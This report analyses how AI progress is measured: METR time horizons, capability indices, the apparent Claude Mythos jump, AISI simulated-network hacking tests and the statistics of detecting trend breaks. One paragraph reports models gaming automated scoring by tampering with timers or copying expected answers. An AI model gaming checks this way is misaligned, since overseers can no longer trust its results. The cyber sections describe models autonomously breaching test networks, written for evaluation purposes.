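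Human times for the long tasks were also weak, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and the rest relied on estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the recorded times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

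METR underestimates how long tasks take people because it averages only successful attempts, leaving out people who struggled for hours and gave up. Accounting for those failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend itself may also be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

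How long an expert takes on a task also depends on how well they know the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on real changes to METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a contractor new to the project two hours, which a maintainer might finish in less than half an hour.

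Models can also pass a test by gaming the scoring. A program scores most runs, so a model asked to speed up some code might tamper with the timer or copy the expected answer from a file. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before changing a score. In the January revision, it also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to game. Any cheating that reviewers miss lengthens the measured horizon, and because there are so few long tasks, reviewers' decisions on two or three of them can change it a good deal.

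#### The choice of tasks

The January revision shows how much the growth rate depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. On the old tasks, their horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a difference of 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. METR found that the new testing software had a relatively small effect on the horizons, and thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

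The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found another weakness. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The new curve was close to straight at most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 3. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

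The best models crossed the flat stretch in about a year, going from a horizon of 4 minutes with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A modest improvement in ability could have produced much of that rise, in which case the 89-day doubling time since 2024 overstates the pace of underlying progress. However, growth stayed fast beyond the flat stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon 5.3 times as long, a doubling every 3.7 months. The flat stretch can't explain that, so at least some of the faster growth after 2024 was probably real. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, since their method doesn't use release dates.

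#### Other kinds of work

These figures come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from public software projects, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for METR's own tasks over a comparable period. The SWE-bench task times are estimates of how long engineers who already know the code would take, which may explain part of the difference.

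Horizons also vary widely between subjects. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that collection, not as constants of the models. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI fails at some spatial puzzles people solve in moments, but quickly does other things that would take a person an extremely long time. A single number of hours can't describe such uneven abilities. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons on everyday work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than on METR's tasks.

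### The update of November 2026

By September, METR had changed how it tested new models. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on only five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another used conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

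On 20 November METR revised its public chart. The new task suite, used by Kinniment and colleagues, has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended work. METR now also publishes an index called the MCI alongside time horizons. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

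A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, and longer than its estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. It also matches the latest ECI figure of 16.6 points a year, which would be 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. So the new chart supports continued fast growth but gives little sign that public models sped up again during 2026. A change in the suite could also hide or create a difference of this size, as the January change did.

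Models performed less impressively on the judgement tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because success may take months to become clear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

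Choosing what to work on is a large part of research, so these results matter for takeoff speed. A model that can do a week of well-defined programming saves a researcher a lot of time, but it may still need the researcher to decide which programming is worth doing. The two judgement tasks are a small sample, though. They show that the models still lacked an important skill in November 2026, but give little evidence of how fast they are acquiring it.

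Measurement is getting harder partly because it takes more expert time. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task can take 160 hours, so thirty such tasks would need up to 4,800 hours, almost twice the total for the original study. Many attempts would fail and give no completion time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, so does the length of the tasks needed to test the best model. Open-ended work also needs expert judges, because a program can't score it.

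### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink rather than stay constant. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), which describes AI passing human ability within a few years, included such a forecast. Suppose the horizon next doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. This total approaches 40 months as *n* grows, so the horizon would become infinite 40 months from now.

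| Horizon reached | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 8.2 months | 7.8 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 23 months | 18 months |
| 100 working years | 49 months | 29 months |
| Infinite | never | 40 months |

An AI has an infinite horizon if its success rate stays above 50% however long the task. If AI becomes more reliable than any expert on projects of every length, its horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if that kind of AI ever arrives, growth in the horizon must become faster than exponential before then.

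There are also reasons to expect the steepening to begin early. Going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires many new skills, such as planning, testing and recovering from mistakes. Going from a one-month project to a two-month project may require few skills that the model doesn't already have. Getting better at catching mistakes could also steepen the trend. Under Ord's half-life idea, a task has the same small chance of fatal failure at every moment. If a model makes one serious mistake per hour of human work and catches 90% of its mistakes, its 50% horizon is about 7 hours. The horizon rises to about 12 hours at 94% and about 35 hours at 98%, so equal increases in the share of mistakes caught add more and more hours.

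That last step assumes that each extra percentage point is as easy as the one before, but engineers often find that each one is harder. If halving the remaining mistakes takes about the same effort each time, the horizon doubles at a constant rate and growth is exponential again. Longer projects may also need skills that rarely matter in shorter ones, including judging what to do next, which the models did poorly in November. Training on longer projects is also slow, because the model has to do a lot of work before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

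The argument from infinity doesn't establish when growth would become faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reached several working lifetimes, when a speedup would hardly matter. A model that only matched human experts could also still have a finite horizon, since METR's experts completed only about half of the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks they attempted. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the pieces are easy to separate, and projects that last for years and can't be split up are rare. If a year-long project is mostly a set of week-long jobs plus the work of coordinating them, a model that learns to coordinate could move from a week to a year very quickly. But each doubling may stay as hard as the last if the main difficulty is keeping the whole project coherent.

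The data so far weakly favour exponential growth over faster-than-exponential growth. METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to data on models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much best. Doubling times later got shorter, which a single exponential doesn't predict, but a one-time switch to a faster exponential explains this about as well as doubling times that keep shrinking.

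*AI 2027*'s curve was far too high in its first year. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter noted that the scenario had an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was still only about an hour. This is good evidence against that curve but much weaker evidence about a gentler one, because the two paths to a one-month horizon in the table differ by less than two weeks. That difference is far too small to detect when the interval for a single model runs from 3 to 12 hours.

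## Jumps at a single release: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they used it to find and fix flaws in their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. But a new top model nearly always beats the last one, so a higher score shows a jump only if it is well above what the existing trend predicted for the model's release date.

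### Months ahead of trend

The usual unit is the time the old trend would have needed to reach the new score:

months ahead = 12 × (score − trend line on the release date) / (trend's points per year)

Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 and updated its own index, the AECI. The trend through eight earlier Claude models, ending with Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which put it 5.1 months ahead of the trend (12 × 5.8 / 13.6). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead.

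A small error in the score changes the estimated lead considerably. If the AECI could be off by 3 points either way, as the public index can be for recent models, Mythos could have been anywhere from 2.5 to 7.8 months ahead. The lead also depends on the announcement date, since announcing a model a month later shortens its lead by a month. Anthropic had no immediate plans for a public release, so it may have announced Mythos earlier in development than usual, which would exaggerate the lead.

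The LessWrong essay that asked whether Mythos had started a faster trend gave a higher estimate, over eight months of progress in two months. It used a ratio of slopes that Anthropic had published. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits one straight line up to a chosen earlier model and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5 (a ratio of 1.86), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6 (a ratio of 4.28). Mythos came two months after Opus 4.6, and multiplying those two months by 4.28 gives about 8.6 months of progress.

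This figure is probably too high. At 67.4 points a year, two months would add 11 points, but the essay finds a gain of only 7 or 8 on Anthropic's charts. At the old rate, that gain would have taken five or six months. It took two, so the model was three or four months ahead of the trend, which roughly agrees with the 5.1 above. The ratio also more than doubled just because the break moved closer to Mythos. Dividing a one-off gain by a short enough interval can produce almost any slope. The essay discusses what would follow if the faster pace continued, but concludes that Mythos was probably an outlier.

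### Anthropic's trend and everyone else's

The AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The essay raised the concern that a developer works hardest on the tests it watches every day, so its own index may overstate its models' capabilities. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos at the time, but outsiders converted the AECI result to the public scale and got about 161, which was close to the industry's trend. Epoch AI later fitted a line to the best reasoning models. It passes through about 159.5 in early April, which would put Mythos little more than a month ahead.

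Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the two indices differ because Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that the conversion only placed Mythos beside models from OpenAI and Google as well as earlier Claude models. If so, much of the difference comes from Anthropic catching up. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, and a company that catches up with the leaders can be months ahead of its own trend without changing the industry's.

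The conversion starts from scores on Anthropic's tests, so it can't show whether those tests overstate its models' abilities. Independent results are more useful for that question. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was only about two weeks ahead of the public trend line. That doesn't rule out a bigger gain in coding or hacking, because a broad index would dilute it.

### Did a larger training run cause the gain?

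A developer can get ahead of its trend by spending much more on one training run. If it can't keep increasing spending that fast, the result is only a level jump. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. Leaks also described a new tier of models larger than Opus.

A rough calculation shows that size could account for the whole lead. Suppose training compute ordinarily grows fivefold a year and, using Ho and colleagues' central estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year. Effective compute then grows thirtyfold a year, so five times as much compute is equivalent to ln 5 / ln 30 = 0.47 years of progress, or 5.7 months. This is close to the 5.1-month lead partly by luck, since a model's price is a rough guide to its size and an even rougher one to its training compute.

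The LessWrong essay tried to check the compute directly. Ryan Greenblatt had guessed from Anthropic's total chip supply that training took about 10^27 operations. That roughly matched Epoch AI's long-run trend for training compute, so the run was not unusually large for the industry. It may still have been so for Anthropic, but the essay found no reliable figures for the company's recent models.

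Opus 4.7 is a better test because it belongs to the older, smaller tier. If Anthropic's research had sped up overall, Opus 4.7 should also have been well above the line. It was almost exactly on the line, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took as further evidence that Mythos was ahead because of its size. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) reported that the next model in that tier, Opus 4.8, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Neither result shows whether Mythos later sped up research at Anthropic, and Opus 4.7 came out too soon for Mythos to have helped much with it.

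Mowshowitz had argued earlier, in *Claude Mythos #3*, that Mythos was not a trend break given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to increase size effectively was a trend break. He and Todd disagree about whether the increase can be repeated. If Anthropic can make each generation much larger than the last, the slope rises until money or chips run out, but if it can do so only once, the old slope returns.

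Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research", because the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. It kept the details secret, though outside reviewers saw more of them. A research advance and a larger training run could both have contributed. Neither would involve AI speeding up its own development, so even a large jump at Mythos would be weak evidence of a feedback loop.

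Todd considered four explanations for the jump: a fluke or some catching up, an unusual increase in compute, general agentic skills that make further progress easier, and AI that had made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast. The last two would imply continued acceleration, but Todd found the first two most plausible. The evidence suggested that AI had helped researchers far less than the fourth explanation requires. Todd preferred an estimate that AI had raised their productivity 1.6-fold, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold because research also needs compute.

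Other evidence was mixed. The time horizon of Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate and on it or slightly below at 80%, while Mythos was too strong for METR's tasks to measure well. Revenue was growing faster, mainly because of Anthropic. The price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Todd expects such a rise if the value of AI workers grows faster than the supply of chips, but a burst of demand for coding tools would have the same effect. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell, and proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. On the public index, those releases stayed close to the trend through the summer.

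### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The case for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) from turning a known weakness into a working attack (exploit development). An exploit might be, for example, an input that makes a program run the attacker's code.

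For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but even a 3-month lead for Mythos would be substantial. Mythos also leads all developers' models, so Anthropic catching up with its rivals can't explain the jump.

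Several testers had nevertheless found Mythos no better than GPT-5.5. Some had used an early version of Mythos, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Others had used benchmarks on which both models were near the highest achievable score, which can be well below 100%. For example, ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. The gap between the models became clear only with newer, harder tests.

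Discovery is harder to judge because every benchmark that measures only discovery was already too easy. Mozilla rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for an equally thorough search, and Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl's code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in discovery for a fixed budget was unclear, and that Mythos's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

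#### The spike in disclosures

Software companies publish the flaws they learn of in a shared catalogue, as entries called CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that 21 major organisations had disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, over 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 for June and 2,500 for July. Revised severity ratings had raised the pre-Mythos record from about 440 to 490, so June's total was a little over three times that record and July's about five times.

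The increase extends beyond those companies. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) has monthly totals from all reporting organisations. Adding the flaws rated high and critical gives:

| Month | Serious flaws disclosed |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 |
| March | 2,926 |
| April | 2,561 |
| June | 4,125 |
| August | 7,045 |
| October | 8,492 |
| November | 7,995 |

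The March count was already well above the previous year's average, although Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April. Partners had started using it before the announcement, which may explain part of the increase. Poleg's separate count covering twenty vendors, in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, shows a rise under way in February. OpenAI also started a similar programme in May, so not everything that followed can be attributed to Mythos.

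The number of disclosed flaws is a poor guide to how fast models are improving, because it depends on how many organisations are looking, how much they spend and how soon they publish. A single jump in ability could produce months of rising totals as more companies adopted the model and worked through years of old flaws. Once they had fixed most of those, the totals could fall even while models kept getting better. The spike is much better evidence that AI had become useful for finding flaws at scale than that progress had sped up.

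### When steady gains look like leaps

Fox calls the model's hacking ability a "dangerous threshold effect" in *5 Takes on Mythos*. Ability can rise gradually and still have sudden consequences, because an attack that gets most of the way into a network usually achieves little. Scores on tests that count only complete attacks can jump for the same reason.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete the chain, in 3 of 10 attempts. The completion rate therefore rose from zero to 30%, while average progress rose from 16 steps with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos.

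Ord's half-life idea, with the same chance of a fatal failure at every step, shows how both can be true.

| Chance of failure per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

The middle two rows resemble the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos. At a 19% completion rate, a model would fail all ten attempts about one time in eight. Halving the failure rate once could therefore turn a network that no model had beaten into one that a model beats fairly often, and the next halving might look just as dramatic. In May, a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported. In reality, some steps are much harder than others, and models can retry after a mistake. The result also depends on how long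 they can keep trying, and Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. It had stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find a route that the network's designers did not know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

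Modest improvements in single skills can make a big difference to a long attack, which may help explain the apparent leap from no successes to nothing but successes. An attack that chains ten tasks, each with an 85% chance of success, would work only 20% of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on finer tests. The security company also found a sharp increase overall, but smaller differences on individual tasks. Average success rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evading detection, it barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

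A pass-or-fail test can also hide progress. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records on Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Time therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 and cost by a factor of 2.6, which the success rate didn't show.

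The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. If the error helped all three models equally, it doesn't explain why only two passed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out a bigger obstacle to measuring the pace, which is that AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Without a common scale, the two results can't show how many months ahead of trend the Astra models were.

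AISI has a continuous measure, a cyber version of the time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, but left open whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. By December AISI had raised its forecasts several times in a year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

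## What a short series of observations can show

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored above AISI's trend for hacking ability, but two new points are too few to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. Ordinary regression theory gives a formula for the number of releases needed, which depends on how far scores scatter around their trend.

### The error of a slope

Suppose the underlying trend is a straight line, and each release lands somewhat above or below it because some models turn out better than others and tests measure them imperfectly. A model released at time *t*ᵢ then scores

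*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* *t*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where *b* is the slope in points a year and *e*ᵢ is the scatter, with standard deviation *σ*. The least-squares estimate of the slope is

*b̂* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) *y*ᵢ / Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

where *t̄* is the average release date. This is a weighted sum of the scores, and releases far from the middle of the period get the most weight. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the estimate is *σ*² Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)² divided by the square of Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)². One of the sums cancels, and taking the square root gives the standard error:

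SE = *σ* / √Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

Suppose a developer has a scatter of 2.5 points and releases a model every two months. Six months contain four releases, which fall one and three months either side of the midpoint. Their squared distances from the midpoint, measured in years, add up to 0.139. The square root of that is 0.373, so the standard error is 2.5 / 0.373, or about 6.7 points a year. Twelve months contain seven releases, which raises the sum to 0.778 and lowers the standard error to about 2.8 points a year.

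If the true rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and the old slope is treated as known, the difference of 15 points is 2.2 standard errors after six months and 5.3 after twelve. An estimate of exactly 30 would have a 95% range of 17 to 43 after six months and 24 to 36 after twelve. A conventional 5% test would detect the doubling only about six times in ten after six months, but almost always after twelve.

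Even the six-month result is optimistic, because it depends on the observer already knowing the scatter. Estimating the scatter from the same four releases would widen the range to 1 to 59 points a year. Uncertainty about the old slope matters less, because two years of earlier releases would determine it to within about 1.1 points. The remaining uncertainty would raise the twelve-month error only from 2.8 to 3.0.

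All these errors are proportional to *σ*. The thirteen record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's public list scatter by about 1.2 points around their trend line, and using that value for *σ* would halve every error above. A single developer's releases can vary more, as the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 showed.

### Why compounding takes longer to see

If releases keep coming at a fixed rate, doubling the length of the window doubles the number of releases and their typical distance from its midpoint. The sum of the squared distances grows eightfold, so the error of the slope falls by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. In general, the error is inversely proportional to the window's length raised to the power 1.5.

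To detect compounding, an observer has to estimate whether the slope itself is changing. The simplest way is to add a term *ct*² to the line, so that the rate changes by 2*c* every year. Only the departures from a straight line carry information about *c*, and these grow with the square of the window. Doubling the window makes them four times as large and doubles the number of releases, so the sum of squares grows 32-fold and the error falls by √32, or 5.7. That is the 2.5th power. (With only a few releases, both improvements are somewhat smaller.)

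The table uses the same developer. Its last column shows the true bend in the curve divided by the error in measuring it. This is for the compounding case from the start of the report, in which the rate jumps to 30 points a year and then grows by 50% a year.

| Window | Releases | Error of the slope (points a year) | Error of the yearly change in slope | Compounding: true bend ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
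| 6 months | 4 | 6.7 | 90 | 0.15 |
| 12 months | 7 | 2.8 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 18 months | 10 | 1.7 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 13 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The compounding therefore takes about 18 months to show up as clearly as the doubling did after six. After one year, the best straight line through the compounding series has a slope of 37 points a year, and without scatter, none of the seven releases would be more than 1.1 points from it. The real scatter is more than twice that. An observer could be confident that the rate of progress had at least doubled, but be unable to tell whether it was steady at 37 points a year or had already reached 45 and was still rising. Over the following year, the steady trend would add 37 points and the compounding one about 55.

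A short series may not show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted two curves that level off to METR's time horizons, one for base models and one for reasoning. The base-model curve passed its steepest point just after o1-preview came out, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its steepest point in the near future and then plateau. The paper tested the fit on the same data it had used to draw the curves, which is a weak test with so few models. Horizons were still doubling every few months in November 2026, so the plateau had not arrived by then, but the early data would also fit a later plateau.

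### Choosing the break after seeing the data

The worked case also assumes that the observer knows when the new trend began. With a known date, the standard method is the Chow test, as *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the date, and compares the squared errors that remain. For *n* releases and two straight lines,

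F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (*n* − 4)]

where RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line and RSS₂ is the sum around the pair. A large F means that splitting the series removed more error than chance would explain.

The analyst usually doesn't know the date of a break, so they test every plausible date and keep the largest F statistic. This is the sup-F test, and it needs a much higher threshold than a test at one known date, because the largest of many statistics tends to be large even when there is no break. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Picking the model where a chart seems to bend and then running an ordinary Chow test there raises the false alarm rate in the same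 way.

Textbook thresholds for the sup-F test come from theory about long series. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always using a bootstrap instead. The analyst generates many artificial series with similar scatter but no break, searches each the same way, and checks how often the largest F exceeds the one from the real series.

Nearly all tests that search for a break date also exclude dates near either end of the series, as the review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) points out, because a line can fit almost any two or three points. Those tests therefore can't show whether AI has *just* sped up. Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview illustrate the problem. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later segment contained only two releases, two months apart. At a scatter of 2.5 points, a slope from two such releases has a standard error of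 21 points a year.

The 2024 acceleration had more data behind it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested 5,000 possible break dates on 17 record scores, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period. To measure the uncertainty, it randomly resampled the data 2,000 times and repeated the search. The 90% ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The break is therefore fairly secure, but its size and date are much less certain.

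*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, found something similar for time horizons by re-estimating the break date a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the estimates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Almost none came after mid-May 2024, four months before o1-preview. As with the ECI, however, a jump in September could have shown up as a bend in the spring, so these early dates do not rule out reasoning models as the cause.

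Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the usual penalty for extra parameters is strict enough when deciding whether to add a second line. One suggested starting from explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and updating them. Epoch AI's comparison favoured the bent line by a factor of 5.7, which would change those odds to 5.7 to 4 in favour of a break, a probability of 59%. Starting from even odds would give 85%. Neither figure is close to proof, and Epoch AI had not compared the bent line with a smooth exponential curve.

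Fast detection also brings false alarms. In simulations with 40 to 120 models a year, Ho and colleagues detected a doubled rate within two to three months, much sooner than the worked case would suggest. They had many more models than one developer releases, and their detector raised an alarm whenever the later slope was at least a set multiple of the earlier one, with the change placed at whatever date fitted best. Its false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one period in five contained a doubling, and the detector caught every one, only 40% of its alarms would be real. With that multiple set at 2, the detector would also have narrowly missed the 2024 acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm or reject.

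### When the scatter is not random

The formula for the standard error assumes that each release's error is independent of the last. The errors may be correlated, because successive models often share a base model and because misjudging the difficulty of one new benchmark can raise or lower all the newest scores together. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error over seven releases rises from 2.8 to 3.5, and in a long series it would be 1.7 times the formula's value. The risk of misreading the data is greater than these increases suggest, because correlated errors drift slowly and look like a trend.

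Climate researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Space-time signatures of surface warming accelerations since 1970* fits joined straight lines to temperature records and lets part of each error carry over into the next. *On the definition and identifiability of the alleged “hiatus” in global warming* calculates the warming trend over windows of different lengths ending in each year from 1984 to 2014. The trend was always statistically significant over 17 years or more, but short windows could show an apparent pause at any time, even though the planet was warming throughout. AI scores rise much faster relative to their scatter, so fewer years are needed to detect a trend, but a short window can still mislead in either direction.

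#### Series that keep only records

Many charts of AI progress drop every model that did not beat all earlier ones. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, worked out how such series behave when each entry is a steady drift plus independent scatter. With no drift, the *n*th entry has a 1/*n* chance of being a record, so records become rare. With an upward drift, they normally keep coming at a constant rate. If the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail, that rate is

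share of entries that are records = 1 − e^(−*c*)

where *c* is the drift per entry divided by 0.78 standard deviations. The hypothetical developer gains 2.5 points per release at the old rate and 5 at the new one, so the share of releases that set records rises from 72% to 92%. Records would come more often even though the developer still released six models a year. A count of records therefore mixes up the pace of progress with the pace of releases.

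Filtering for records would slightly understate a doubling in the rate of progress. Records tend to benefit from luck, and on the same assumptions they average 0.6 points above the true trend at the old rate and 0.2 points above it at the new one. The distortion is larger when the number of competitors changes. Going from 6 to 12 releases a year, with no change in underlying progress, would raise the record line by about 0.8 points, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

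Leaving out models that don't set a record is a bigger problem. When Anthropic looked for a change of slope, it ignored any model that did not advance its frontier. That rule would exclude Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview but is the best evidence that Anthropic's older tier was still on the old trend. One of the alternative datasets in Epoch AI's April study avoids this problem by including the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record.

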